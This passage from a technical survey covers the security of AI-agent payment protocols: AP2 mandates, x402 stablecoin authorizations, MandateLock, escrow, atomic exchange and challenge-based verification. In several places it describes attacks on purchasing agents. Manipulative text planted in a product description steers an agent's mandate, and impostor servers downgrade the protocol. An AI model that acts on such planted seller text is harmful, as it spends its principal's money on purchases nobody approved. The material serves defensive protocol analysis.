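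Aviv and colleagues recommend that the Trusted Surface display the exact maximum, indicate when the payee is unrestricted, and reject any maximum above the user's own limit. The Trusted Surface can enforce that limit only if it gets it from somewhere other than the agent; for example, the manager could enter $2,000 directly on the phone.

### Forty-eight threats to AP2

The camera attack is one of five that Aviv and colleagues demonstrated. They catalog 48 threats to AP2 and sort them into five families, according to what each one corrupts:

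| Family | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of a mandate | 10 | The approval screen displays one order while the user signs another |
| The authority behind a signature | 9 | Someone steals the agent's key |
| Trusted software and directories | 13 | The agent connects to an impostor's server |
| The state of a transaction | 9 | Someone presents an old mandate again |
| Accountability records | 7 | A marketplace hides the company that sold the goods |

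Eight threats were rated "high". Each threat's score is the average of a conventional severity rating and a rating of how much the threat involves agents, both out of ten, reduced by 3% because the attacks are demonstrations rather than real incidents. Manipulating what the agent reads before it drafts a mandate scores 8.3 for severity and 6.5 for agent involvement, or 7.2 overall, just above the threshold of 7.0. Presenting an old mandate again has a higher severity rating, 8.9, but scores only 4.0 for agent involvement when there is a single agent, so its overall score is 6.3, or "medium". A company deciding what to fix first should therefore not treat the eight as the only serious threats.

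Eight outside experts scored 25 of the threats with the same method, and 92.5% of their ratings matched the original severity level. This agreement does not show how often the attacks would work in practice. No complete public AP2 service existed at the time, so the researchers built their own. They did not test how card networks or banks would react.

In another demonstration, an impostor's server supports only AP2 v0.1 and offers the agent an address that differs from the genuine one by a single character. If the agent doesn't compare the addresses exactly, it uses the old version, which lacks the protections against repeated use that v0.2 introduced. The signatures remain valid, so neither the buyer nor the seller notices. The agent should refuse to continue unless the address matches exactly.

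*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addresses repeated use by tying each mandate to its circumstances with a single-use nonce. Louck and colleagues report that this adds about 3.8 milliseconds. The nonce would stop someone from presenting the manufacturer's mandate twice, but it would not stop a seller from persuading the agent to make the wrong purchase the first time.

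According to You and colleagues, *A formal analysis of agent payment protocols* (Jiang and others, 2026) verifies AP2 and three other protocols with Tamarin. This program takes a mathematical model of a protocol and either finds an attack or proves that the model has none of a given kind. Aviv and colleagues caution that such an analysis misses manipulation before signing if its model contains only the signed messages. For example, it might prove that nobody can change a mandate for the $1,990 sensors, but it would not show whether someone had manipulated the agent into choosing them.

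### Credentials from the card networks

An open mandate names the agent's key, but the seller may also want to know whose agent it is dealing with. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which appeared in late 2025, the agent signs its web requests with HTTP Message Signatures, and the seller checks the signature against a key that Visa or another trusted party lists for that agent. The seller can then tell a recognized shopping agent from an unknown program before offering checkout.

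Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is closer to AP2's mandates because it records what the user authorized. BlindPay's *AP2 vs ACP vs x402* reports that Mastercard contributed it in April 2026, the same month Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. Louck and colleagues classify it as evidence for later disputes rather than a way to prevent a bad purchase. In the sensor purchase, it could help the manufacturer show that it had authorized only model A, but only after the sensors had been paid for.

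Knowing an agent's identity does not protect the agent from manipulation by the seller. In *Poisoned Mandates*, a poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, Bhorpe, Bhujang and Behera placed manipulative text in a single product description and followed it through AP2's sample software from start to finish. They needed only a registered merchant with an ordinary storefront. They point out that AP2, Visa's protocol, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe all fail to treat product descriptions as text an attacker may have written.

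## Tying a token payment to the purchase it pays for

When the manufacturer pays by card under AP2, the credential provider can compare the payment with the mandate before money moves. If the purchasing agent pays with a stablecoin (a digital token meant to be worth a fixed amount of ordinary money), nobody is responsible for this check. The token contract, a program on the blockchain, transfers the tokens when it receives a valid signature, and it has no access to the mandate.

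The $100 compatibility check is well suited to such a payment because one agent is buying data from another. Suppose the purchasing agent pays in USDC, a dollar stablecoin issued by the company Circle. It makes the payment on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built on top of Ethereum.

### How an x402 payment works

Coinbase released the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. Its name comes from "402 Payment Required", a status code that the web's designers reserved long ago. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain*, describe a typical payment, which for the compatibility check would look like this:

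1. The purchasing agent asks the checking agent's server for a compatibility check.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms, which include the price, the token, the address to pay and a time limit.
3. The purchasing agent signs an authorization for the transfer and repeats its request with the authorization attached.
4. The server sends the authorization to a facilitator, a third party that compares it with the terms.
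5. The server runs the check.
6. The facilitator submits the authorization to the token contract and pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas.
7. The server sends the result.

The purchasing agent doesn't need an account with the seller, but once the payment is on the blockchain, it is practically irreversible, with no equivalent of a card chargeback. Most x402 payments are tiny. Wang and colleagues cite over 150 million payments worth over $40 million, an average of roughly 27 cents each.

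### What the signature covers

Kim, Britz and Knott (2020), in *ERC-3009*, define the authorization that x402 uses for fixed prices on Base. The standard is also known as EIP-3009. The payer signs six fields:

| Field | In the compatibility check | What the token contract does |
|---|---|---|
| from | The manufacturer's address | Checks that the signature belongs to this address |
| to | The checking company's address | Sends the tokens there |
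| value | 100,000,000, because USDC counts in millionths of a dollar | Transfers exactly this amount |
| validAfter | 2:00 p.m. | Refuses the payment until this time has passed |
| validBefore | 2:05 p.m. | Refuses the payment from this time on |
| nonce | 32 random bytes | Refuses the payment if this payer has already used the nonce |

The signature also covers a domain, which names the token contract and the blockchain. In simplified form, the payer signs the digest

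*d* = H(0x1901 ‖ H(*domain*) ‖ H(*type*, *from*, *to*, *value*, *validAfter*, *validBefore*, *nonce*))

where H is Keccak-256, Ethereum's usual hash function, 0x1901 is a fixed prefix, and *type* identifies the kind of message. Because of the domain, nobody can reuse the authorization on another blockchain. It also determines which program can accept the signature. For example, Circle offers a service that batches payments, for which the payer signs the same six fields but names Circle's batching contract in the domain. The USDC contract would reject that signature.

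The six fields do not include the data sheet, the order number, the facilitator or a total budget. *x402 Specification v2* leaves payer-side budget management out of scope, so the purchasing agent could sign fifty authorizations for $100 each, and all of them would be valid if the address held $5,000. The "from" field does not identify a company. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that one operator may control many paying and receiving addresses.

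The standard has two versions of the transfer: transferWithAuthorization, which anyone can submit, and receiveWithAuthorization, which only the recipient can submit. x402 uses the first, so an outside facilitator can submit the payment, but so can anyone else who has the signature.

### Measuring the authority gap

You and colleagues call the difference between what the buyer approved and what the signature permits the authority gap. They compare two sets of histories, where a history is a sequence of blockchain transactions:

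Gap(*M*, σ) = Possible(σ) \ Allowed(*M*)

*M* is the mandate and σ is the signature. Allowed(*M*) contains the histories that fit the mandate: either no money moves, or the named facilitator makes one payment of the exact amount, to the right seller, in the permitted period and for the right order. Possible(σ) contains every history that an attacker could get the blockchain to accept. The sign \ means "without", so the gap contains every history that is possible but not allowed. If the gap is empty, the signature enforces exactly the mandate.

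The paper distinguishes nine classes of violation, two of which are possible with an ordinary x402 payment:

| Class | What would happen in the compatibility check | With an ordinary x402 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The $100 goes to someone else | Prevented |
| Overdraw | One transfer takes more than $100 | Prevented |
| Total | Several transfers together take more than $100 | Prevented |
| Late | The transfer happens after the deadline | Prevented |
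| Redeemer | Someone other than the chosen facilitator submits the payment | Possible |
| Order | The seller's software accepts the payment for a different $100 order | Possible |
| Chain | The transfer happens on another blockchain | Prevented |
| Residual | The signature allows further transfers after the $100 | Prevented |
| Revoke | The transfer happens after the manufacturer cancels it | Prevented if the cancellation reaches the blockchain first |

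Preventing all nine classes in the table does not guarantee that the gap is empty. Some payment methods use an allowance, which lets a named spender draw tokens up to a limit. If the mandate permits only a single payment of $100, a spender with a $100 allowance could still take $50 twice, and none of the nine classes covers this.

You and colleagues worked out which violations each of 12 payment methods allows. These are seven of them:

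| Method | Violations still possible |
|---|---|
| Allowance for the exact amount | Payee, late, order |
| Unlimited allowance | Payee, overdraw, total, late, order, residual |
| Plain transfer through Permit2, a contract that manages allowances | Payee, order |
| Ordinary x402 payment | Redeemer, order |
| x402 payment with the purchase terms in the nonce | Redeemer |
| Direct charge through Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol (CPP) | None of the nine |
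| MandateLock, the paper's own contract | None of the nine |

To test these predictions, the researchers copied the code of USDC, Permit2 and CPP from Base and attacked it on their own computers. They tested twelve methods against nine attacks, skipping two of the 108 combinations because the blockchain's transaction format already prevents the attack. They tried each of the other 106 on 300 random purchases, and all 31,800 trials matched the predictions.

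The number of trials overstates the evidence, because all 300 purchases in each combination had the same outcome. The experiment therefore amounts to 106 different checks. The same people wrote both the predictions and the attacks. In addition, one failed attack does not prove that every attack of that class would fail.

### What someone with the signature can do

Between May and November 2026, You and colleagues sampled 26,653 USDC authorizations redeemed on Base. Anyone holding the signature could have submitted 98.7% of them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that an x402 payment looks like any other EIP-3009 USDC transfer on the blockchain. To identify x402 payments, You and colleagues compared the senders with a public list of facilitators. Of the 23,156 authorizations they could decode, 97.8% came from x402 facilitators.

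The 98.7% figure measures exposure, not theft. Someone who obtains the $100 authorization can disrupt the purchase but cannot divert the money, because the signature fixes the recipient and amount. According to *Exact Scheme*, x402's rules for fixed-price payments, even the facilitator can send the money only to the address in the seller's terms.

A payer can be charged without receiving the purchase if someone submits the payment before the facilitator does. In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, Li, Wang and Wang (2026) took the authorization from a request to a live service on Base's test network and submitted it themselves. The payer lost 0.0001 test dollars, and the service's attempt to collect failed because the nonce had already been used. The service then responded that payment was required. In the same way, the checking company could receive the $100 while its server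 refused to send the result.

To do this, an attacker needs access to the request, for example through a proxy that decrypts web traffic or a program that logs it. The server could limit the damage by looking up the nonce on the blockchain, where the token contract records its use. If the server found a $100 transfer to its own address that it had not yet credited to any order, it could deliver the result.

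Whoever holds a signed authorization can also delay submitting it. In the Base sample, half of the payments still had at least 296 seconds before expiry when they were submitted, and 0.6% had more than 30 days. If the facilitator reports an error but keeps the authorization, and the purchasing agent immediately signs a new one, both can go through and the manufacturer pays $200. Before signing again, the agent should wait for the old authorization to expire or cancel it on the blockchain. EIP-3009 doesn't require tokens to support cancellation, but USDC does.

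Finally, a seller could accept one payment for two orders. Suppose the manufacturer orders a check of model A and another of model B, for $100 each. If the seller's software checks only the recipient and the amount, it could accept the same payment for both. In 20-second samples, 40.1% of payments overlapped with another that had the same payer, recipient and amount. Random nonces distinguish such payments, but the seller still has to record which nonce it received for which order.

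### Paying for one service and getting another

Many sellers do not keep the necessary records. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Coinbase's four official software libraries for x402 and found that none reliably checked which service a payment was for. The Java library compared the requested web address with a field in the payment message, but the signature did not cover that field, so a buyer could change it. In a controlled test, a payment for one service unlocked another at the same price in all 100 attempts.

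Ling and colleagues also examined a public directory of 24,875 services. Of its 868 web hosts, 331 (38%) offered several services at the same price. The researchers did not attack these sellers, so the directory shows only where such a swap might work. The seller would still receive the right price, but a buyer could use the payment for an available item to get one that had sold out, or get around limits on who may use a service.

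A server can also accept the same payment repeatedly if it doesn't record it. Li and colleagues sent one payment of a tenth of a cent to a test service in 1,000 simultaneous requests. The service answered 248 of them, although the blockchain recorded only one transfer. The nonce prevents a second transfer but doesn't stop the server from delivering again, so the server has to reserve the nonce for one order before it delivers anything, just as a gateway has to record a nonce when it accepts a request.

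A web cache can also leak paid content. In another test, a proxy stored a paid answer and sent it to all 1,000 clients that had not paid. A standard instruction not to store the answer prevented this.

### Delivering before the money arrives

In step 4 of an x402 payment, the facilitator confirms only that the payment looks valid. If the server delivers the result at that point, the payment can still fail, for example because the buyer has since spent the money elsewhere. According to Wang and colleagues, an older version of one of Coinbase's libraries released the result anyway.

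Researchers tested 15 facilitators, which together handled 99% of x402 transactions, against eight security rules. Every facilitator broke at least one rule, and 14 broke the rule requiring them to check a payment again just before submitting it. In two cases, the researchers confirmed that an attacker could get goods without paying.

The most serious flaw put a facilitator's own money at risk. Some wallets are programs, and a payer may include instructions for creating one. One facilitator carried out these instructions without checking them, so an attacker could have replaced them with an instruction to transfer the facilitator's tokens. The limits in the payer's signature do not prevent this, because the facilitator signs the transaction with its own key.

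A payment that has reached the blockchain may also disappear if the network replaces its most recent blocks. Li and colleagues recommend waiting for at least 12 blocks when the goods are worth more than $10, which took about 25 seconds in their simulation. That delay hardly matters for a $100 compatibility check. In the simulation, servers that did not wait went unpaid in up to 5.18% of cases, mostly because the researchers assumed that each payment had a 5% chance of disappearing. They saw no blocks replaced on the test network.

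Prices that depend on usage are harder to secure. Under x402's "upto" scheme, the buyer signs a maximum, and the seller collects the actual price afterwards. Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests to an AI service with a maximum of one cent. The service delivered 4.7 cents' worth of text but collected only a tenth of a cent, because it had checked each request against the same unspent allowance. Locking up the maximum in advance would prevent this.

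### Putting the purchase terms into the nonce

Ling and colleagues propose adding a hash of the whole request to the signed fields. The signature would then be valid for only one service. But the existing USDC contract calculates the digest from exactly six fields, so it would reject a signature over seven.

You and colleagues leave the token unchanged and use a field that is already there. The payer can choose any 32 bytes as the nonce, and the token contract checks only that they are new. Instead of random bytes, the payer can therefore use a hash of the purchase terms:

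*n* = H(*terms*)

The seller calculates the same hash from its own offer and compares it with the nonce. If the payment was for the check of model B, the nonce does not match the order for model A. In the experiments, this change alone reduced successful order attacks from 300 to 0. Two otherwise identical orders need different order numbers, because the token contract refuses a second payment with the same nonce.

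A draft published by the IETF makes a similar link by including a digest in the payment receipt that ties the payment to the work. This link is useful as evidence, but the token contract does not check the receipt.

The hash in the nonce does not prevent others from submitting the payment. To prevent this, the payer has to use the second version of the transfer, which only the recipient can submit. But most sellers have ordinary addresses, which cannot run a program when the facilitator submits a transaction. The payer could name the facilitator as the recipient, but then the facilitator would receive the money and might keep it.

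MandateLock solves this with a small contract that receives the money and immediately forwards it. The compatibility check would proceed as follows:

1. The manufacturer approves the terms, including the seller, the exact price, the period, the facilitator, the order number and a digest of the request.
2. Its wallet calculates *n* = H(*tag*, *chain*, *L*, *terms*), where *tag* is a domain tag and *L* is MandateLock's address.
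3. The wallet signs an authorization for $100 with *L* as the recipient and *n* as the nonce.
4. The facilitator sends the terms and the signature to MandateLock.
5. MandateLock checks the token, the time and that the sender is the facilitator named in the terms. It then calculates *n* again from the terms it received.
6. MandateLock asks the token contract for the money. The token contract checks the payer's signature, including the nonce, and transfers the $100 to MandateLock.
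7. MandateLock checks that it received exactly $100, forwards that amount to the seller and publishes *n* with the order number.
8. The seller calculates *n* from its own offer and looks for it among the published values.

Steps 5 to 7 form a single blockchain transaction. If any of them fails, the blockchain cancels them all, so the money cannot get stuck halfway.

If a dishonest facilitator replaces the seller's address with its own in step 4, MandateLock calculates a different nonce, the signature does not match, and the token contract rejects the payment. A dishonest buyer could sign terms with a price of $1 for the same order. That payment would go through, but its nonce would not match the seller's $100 offer, so the seller would not deliver.

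Coinbase's CPP already combines a hash of the terms with a contract that receives the money. It accounted for only 0.5% of the payments in the Base sample. Unlike MandateLock, CPP can also hold and refund money. *Add authCapture scheme specification* (A1igator, 2026) proposed an x402 payment scheme based on CPP, and the project adopted the scheme in May.

### Why the signature now enforces the terms

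You and colleagues prove that MandateLock closes the authority gap, provided that four assumptions hold:

- The token contract follows EIP-3009.
- The payer has an ordinary address with a key, and nobody can forge its signatures.
- Nobody can find two sets of terms with the same hash.
- The payer's wallet signs an authorization for MandateLock only if the user has approved the terms, and it calculates the nonce from those terms.

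An attacker wins if a payment through MandateLock breaks the approved terms. The probability of this has an upper limit:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Pr[forgery] + Pr[collision]

The proof covers any payment that MandateLock has completed. The token contract must have accepted a signed authorization containing the nonce that MandateLock calculated. If the payer never signed that authorization, the attacker forged the signature. If the payer signed it for other terms, the attacker found two sets of terms with the same hash. Otherwise, the payer approved these terms, and MandateLock's checks enforce them. The probabilities of a forgery and of a hash collision are both negligible.

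In a further test, You and colleagues sent MandateLock 10,800 payments with one changed term each, and it rejected all of them.

The assumptions leave some risks. Circle can change the USDC contract, and it could block MandateLock's address, which would stop all payments through it. The facilitator can still refuse to submit a payment. The proof does not cover wallets that are programs. The security of payments from those wallets depends on the wallet's own signature check (Zhang and Chan, 2024, *ERC-7598*).

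### What the protection costs

A MandateLock payment uses 98,084 units of gas, 25% more than the 78,588 for a transfer that only the recipient can submit. CPP uses 151,358 units. At prices from November 2026, MandateLock cost $0.00090 per payment, compared with $0.00072 for an ordinary x402 transfer.

The difference is irrelevant for the $100 compatibility check. But the median payment in the Base sample was only $0.0055, and the fee rises from 13% to 16% of that amount. You et al. suggest combining several payments to save gas.

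### What the wallet displays

MandateLock also makes the payment harder for a person to check. The wallet displays the seller's address as the recipient in an ordinary x402 payment, but with MandateLock the recipient in the signed fields is MandateLock itself, and the seller appears only inside the hash.

You et al. tried this with MetaMask, a popular wallet. The approval screen showed MandateLock's address and the amount, but not the seller or the order. When they changed the order, only the nonce on the screen changed. A manager would see almost the same screen for a check of model A and a check of model B, and could not tell from the nonce which was which.

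The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025 shows how dangerous it is to sign a transaction that differs from the one on the screen. Bybit kept funds in a wallet that required several people to sign, which they did through a website from the company Safe. Attackers took over a Safe developer's computer and changed the website's code. The signers saw a routine transfer but approved a change to the program that controlled the wallet. The attackers then took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

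The signatures in the Bybit theft were genuine, so checking them could not have stopped it. MandateLock has the same weakness as the phone approvals in the design by Kodathala and colleagues. If the screen displayed one purchase while the wallet signed another, MandateLock would enforce the terms the wallet signed. The proof's fourth assumption is that this does not happen, but the contract does not prevent it.

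You et al. recommend that wallets receive the terms together with the signing request, calculate the nonce themselves and display the seller, the amount, the order and the facilitator. This would have to happen in software the attacker does not control, ideally on a separate device. No person will look at a screen for a half-cent payment, so the wallet would have to check the terms against preset limits, like those in AP2's open mandates.

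## Releasing payment against proof: escrow, atomic exchange and challenges

MandateLock ensures that the $100 goes to the right company for the right order, but the company receives it whether or not it sends a result. Paying afterwards would shift the risk to the company, because the manufacturer could keep the result and refuse to pay. The two sides can avoid both problems with escrow, in which a third party, often a program on a blockchain, holds the money and then either releases it to the company or refunds the manufacturer.

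Escrow designs differ in what triggers payment. Some release the money after someone has verified evidence of the work, some exchange payment and result in a single step, and some pay automatically unless someone objects in time.

### Paying after verification

TessPay, a proposal from February 2026, holds the payment until the worker's evidence passes a check. Goenka, Pathak and Asthana (2026), in *TessPay*, call this evidence a Proof of Task Execution. The compatibility check would pass through these states:

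| State | What happens | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The purchasing agent deposits $100, and the checking agent starts once the deposit is final | The checking agent never delivers |
| Settlement pending | Verifiers have accepted the evidence, and the system sends the payment | The evidence was false |
| Completed | The checking company has the $100 | The evidence was genuine, but the answer is wrong |
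| Refunded | The evidence failed or came too late, and the $100 goes back | The work was good, but the evidence had a technical fault |

Their follow-up, *TessIndex* (2026), adds a state for disputed payments.

The evidence contains notarized records of the task assignment, the request to the model and any requests to other services. It can also include an attestation from trusted hardware. A signed token adds a hash of the agent's standing instructions and tool settings, which ties the evidence to one version of the agent.

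A group of validators votes on the notarized records. The system then combines all the evidence in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The escrow contract pays when it receives a matching root. The contract doesn't check the records, so the manufacturer has to trust the validators.

In the system Goenka and colleagues describe, a separate component holds the keys and pays whenever the verification system reports a valid proof. An attacker who took over the verification system could therefore trigger payment by reporting a valid proof for work that never happened, although Goenka and colleagues argue that holding the keys separately would prevent such an attacker from stealing money.

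TessPay's checks become stricter as the payment amount rises. Below $10, it may skip notarization and accept a simple receipt from the service. From $10 to $1,000, the range that includes the compatibility check, it requires the full evidence. Above $1,000, it requires several notaries or an attestation, and it waits longer before treating the payment as final.

Such evidence shows only where an answer came from, so the reply "compatible" would earn $100 even if the model had misread the data sheet. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 12 systems and standards for commerce between agents. Seven needed additional assumptions to prevent the acceptance of work that falls short of the requirements, and five did not prevent it at all.

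### Exchanging the payment for the result

In *A402* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), collecting the payment reveals the key to the result. It does this with adaptor signatures, which start as pre-signatures and become valid only when someone adds a secret number *t*. The other side knows the point *T* = *t* · *G*, from which nobody can feasibly compute *t*.

A402 uses the Schnorr signature scheme. The signer has a private key *x* and a public key *P* = *x* · *G*. To sign a payment message *m*, it chooses a random number *k* and computes *R* = *k* · *G* and *e* = H(*R* + *T*, *P*, *m*). In simplified form, the four operations are:

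| Operation | Calculation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-sign | *ŝ* = *k* + *e* · *x* | The signer commits to the payment without completing the signature |
| Pre-verify | *ŝ* · *G* = *R* + *e* · *P* | The other side checks that adding *t* will produce a valid signature |
| Adapt | *s* = *ŝ* + *t* | Anyone who knows *t* completes the signature |
| Extract | *t* = *s* − *ŝ* | Anyone who has both versions learns *t* |

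If *ŝ* were 50 and *t* were 7, the completed signature would be 57, and anyone who had seen both 50 and 57 could subtract to get 7.

The manufacturer first deposits money in a payment channel, which two parties can use for many payments while recording only its opening and closing on the blockchain. A program called the vault manages the channel for the manufacturer's agent. The vault and the checking company's program both run in trusted hardware. One compatibility check then proceeds as follows:

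1. The vault reserves $100 and sends the request. The channel changes from "open" to "locked".
2. The checking program compares the documents, chooses *t* and encrypts the result with it. It sends the vault the encrypted result, *T* and a pre-signature over the amount, the request number and a hash of the result.
3. The vault checks the pre-signature and signs its approval of the payment. The channel is now "pending".
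4. The checking program sends *t*. The vault decrypts the result, credits the $100 and passes the result on. The channel is open again.
5. If the vault does not acknowledge *t*, the checking program completes its signature and collects the money through the blockchain. This publishes the signature, so the vault can extract *t* and decrypt the result.

Either side may disappear partway through:

| Who disappears | What happens |
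|---|---|
| The checking company, before it replies | After a time limit, the $100 becomes available again |
| The vault, before it approves the payment | The checking company has worked for nothing, but nobody can read the result |
| The checking company, after the approval | It does not collect the $100, and the manufacturer can close the channel |
| The vault, after the approval | The checking company collects through the blockchain, which reveals *t* |

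To close the channel without the vault, the manufacturer sends the blockchain the latest balances it has. This starts a challenge window, during which the checking company can submit newer balances. The company has to watch the blockchain or pay someone to do so, because the manufacturer could submit balances from before the last payment.

The formal guarantee covers the vault and the checking company, but not the manufacturer. The vault's program is supposed to forward the result to the manufacturer, but whoever operates the vault's computer could block the message. The manufacturer would then have paid for a result that only the vault had received.

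The adaptor signature also guarantees only that the company reveals *t*. A402 relies on trusted hardware to ensure that *t* decrypts a genuine result. If the company extracted its processor's keys, as researchers did in the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks, it could encrypt an invented answer and still collect the $100. The A402 paper leaves such attacks out of its analysis.

In tests, A402 handled up to 2,875 requests a second, with an average delay of about 350 milliseconds. The tests simulated the service with a fixed delay of 200 milliseconds, and a real compatibility check would usually take longer. The throughput does not fit the protocol as described. At 0.35 seconds each, 2,875 requests a second means about 1,000 were in progress at once, but the test had only 100 channels, and a locked channel accepts no further requests. Either the prototype did not enforce this rule or the paper leaves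 out part of the setup.

The A402 paper puts the cost of opening and closing a channel on Ethereum at $3.35, compared with $95.02 for 100 separate x402 payments. At those prices, a channel becomes cheaper from the fourth payment. On Base, where an x402 transfer costs less than a tenth of a cent, the savings would hardly matter.

### Accepting a result unless someone challenges it

The parties don't need trusted hardware if someone else can repeat the computation. The checking company publishes its result and deposits a bond. If nobody objects during the challenge window, the escrow pays. If someone objects, the two sides narrow their disagreement to one step, and a referee computes only that step.

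*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to refereed delegation, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published in 2013. A client gives a task to several workers, and a referee with little computing power can identify the correct result if at least one worker is honest. Truebit later adapted the idea to blockchains, where a contract can act as the referee.

Suppose the compatibility check takes 4 billion steps. The company and the challenger start from the same documents but end with different answers, so there must be a first step at which they diverge. Both divide the computation into eight sections and publish a digest of the program's state at the end of each. If the digests agree after section 4 but differ after section 5, the first error is in section 5. They divide that section into eight again and repeat the process until one step is left. For *S* steps and *N*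 sections, the number of rounds is

*rounds* = log(*S*) / log(*N*), rounded up

Narrowing a dispute over 4 billion steps to a single step takes 32 rounds if each round halves the range, or 11 if each round splits it into eight. Each side has to commit to its intermediate states, because otherwise it could change an earlier state once it saw where the dispute was heading. *Game of Coding* (2026) illustrates this with a Merkle tree, where the challenger opens only the branch leading to the disputed step.

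### When two honest computers disagree

A language model complicates the challenge because two computers may both run it correctly but round differently and get different results. The referee could then penalize an honest company. One remedy is to make every computer perform the calculations in the same order.

Arun and colleagues built a software library for this, called RepOps. Their dispute system, Verde, uses it to find the first mathematical operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on which two workers disagree. The referee then needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. But the fixed order slows down the workers, and Llama-3.1-8B took about twice as long to produce its output. So far, the library supports only models that run on a single GPU.

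*EigenAI* (2026) also makes the model's output reproducible. If someone disputes an answer, a randomly chosen committee reruns the model and compares the outputs byte for byte. *DiFR* (2025) points out that exact comparisons work if everyone uses the same hardware and software, but that providers often don't.

The other remedy is to allow small differences. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) sets the limit for each operation at three times the variation measured between four types of GPU. A challenger looks for the first operation that exceeds its limit. In the last step, the referee checks the result against a mathematical bound on the possible rounding error. If the result is within that bound, a committee votes using the tighter measured limits. The vote works only if most committee members are honest.

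The measured limits caught every attack in the tests and raised no false alarms in 1,000 honest runs per model. With the mathematical bound alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3-8B changed the model's next token without being detected. Finding one faulty operation in that model took 13 rounds of halving, and the challenger did at most as much computing as a normal run requires. The dispute used about 2.2 million gas, which would cost about $86 at the Ethereum prices in the A402 paper and about two cents at the Base prices that You and colleagues used.

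Some methods shorten the check instead of the dispute. TopLoc stores a compact fingerprint of the model's last internal values, which can reveal that a different model or prompt was used. According to *TensorCommitments* (2026), the verifier still has to rerun the model to check the fingerprint. TensorCommitments instead commits to the internal values so that a few short proofs can replace the rerun. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) commits to the values between sections of the model and proves only some sections. Its tests included a model with 70 billion parameters.

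### How large the bond has to be

A challenge deters cheating only if the company has enough to lose. Suppose the escrow pays *w* = $100, honest work costs *c* = $30, and someone detects a false result with probability *p*. A company that invents its answer spends nothing on the work. If someone catches it, it loses the payment and its bond *B*. The expected profits are:

*honest* = *w* − *c*

*cheating* = (1 − *p*) · *w* − *p* · *B*

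Honest work is more profitable if

*B* > *c* / *p* − *w*

With a detection probability of 10%, the bond must exceed $300 − $100 = $200. At exactly $200, the company earns an average of $70 whether or not it cheats.

The result depends on several assumptions. If cheating means using a smaller model that costs $10, the company saves only $20, and a bond of just over $100 is enough. False alarms raise the required bond, because honest work then carries a risk too. If 1% of honest results also led to the loss of payment and bond, the bond would have to exceed $233. If the escrow released the $100 before anyone could check the work, and could not recover the money, the company would risk only its bond, which would have to exceed $300.

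### Who pays for the checking?

The 10% detection rate has to come from somewhere. Suppose a volunteer can rerun the compatibility check for $30 and receives $100 of the bond for each false result. If a share *f* of all results is false, the average profit from one check is

$100 · *f* − $30

Checking is profitable for volunteers only if more than 30% of the results are false. A bond that deters cheating keeps the share of false results far below that, so volunteers lose money and stop checking. Cheating then becomes profitable again, a problem known as the verifier's dilemma. If the detection rate fell to 1%, the bond would have to exceed $2,900 to deter cheating.

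*A Protocol for Trustless Verification Under Uncertainty* (2025) concludes that workers have no reason to cheat, because challengers can profit from any false result that others can verify. But a challenger has to spend the $30 before it knows whether the result is false, so the potential profit attracts only those who already have reason to suspect the result.

A more reliable solution is to pay for random audits out of the price of every job. Yao and colleagues combine such audits with voluntary challenges. If every audit detects a false result and the escrow waits for it, the manufacturer can choose between more audits and a larger bond:

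| Share of results audited | Average audit cost per job | Bond must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.50 | $500 |
| 10% | $3 | $200 |
| 20% | $6 | $50 |
| 30% | $9 | $0 |

Above 30%, the threat of losing the $100 payment is enough.

The provider must not know in advance which results will be audited. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), auditors send requests as ordinary customers and identify themselves only after receiving the answer. The provider must then prove that it used the model it had committed to. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes testing verifiers at random, since a verifier can be online without checking anything. Hiring two workers for every task, as in Verde, removes the need for volunteers but at least doubles the amount of computation.

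### Accomplices and bribes

A company that expects to be caught can have an accomplice report it first. If the accomplice collects the $100 reward, losing a $200 bond costs the company only $100. The bond would have to exceed $300 to deter cheating as before.

Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, require that part of the bond be destroyed so that the cheater cannot recover all of it through accomplices. They also show that honest challengers lose money on average if there is only one reward and the right to claim it goes to the highest bidder. Competition drives the bids up until the reward no longer covers the cost of checking.

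Rewarding every successful challenger removes the reason to bid, but challenges can still be expensive. Suppose ten challengers each spend $30 on checking and $5 on the dispute. A reward shared equally among them must be at least $350 to cover their costs. If a single random winner took the whole reward, $305 would be enough, because only the winner would pay for the dispute.

The company could also bribe a challenger to stay silent. If exposed, it would lose its $200 bond and the $100 payment still in escrow, or $300 in total. A $150 bribe would cost the company less than that and pay the challenger more than the $100 reward.

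### Missing data, deadlines and stalling

A challenger cannot repeat a computation without its inputs, so if the checking company publishes only a digest of the data sheet it used, nobody can prove the result false. The escrow in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) credits the provider only if a final hash is on the blockchain. The hash prevents the provider from changing its record, but the challenger still needs the data behind it. The rules should therefore require the company to supply the inputs and any requested intermediate states by a deadline, and should treat a refusal as losing the challenge.

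Sometimes the data cannot be public, for example because the manufacturer does not want strangers to read its controllers' specifications. Then only the manufacturer or an auditor it has chosen can challenge the result.

Each message in a dispute needs a deadline. If each side has 30 minutes per round, a party that always waits until the last moment could use up five and a half hours over 11 rounds without breaking a rule. A limit on each side's total time helps reduce this delay. If deadlines are too short, an honest challenger could lose because its connection fails or someone keeps its message off the blockchain.

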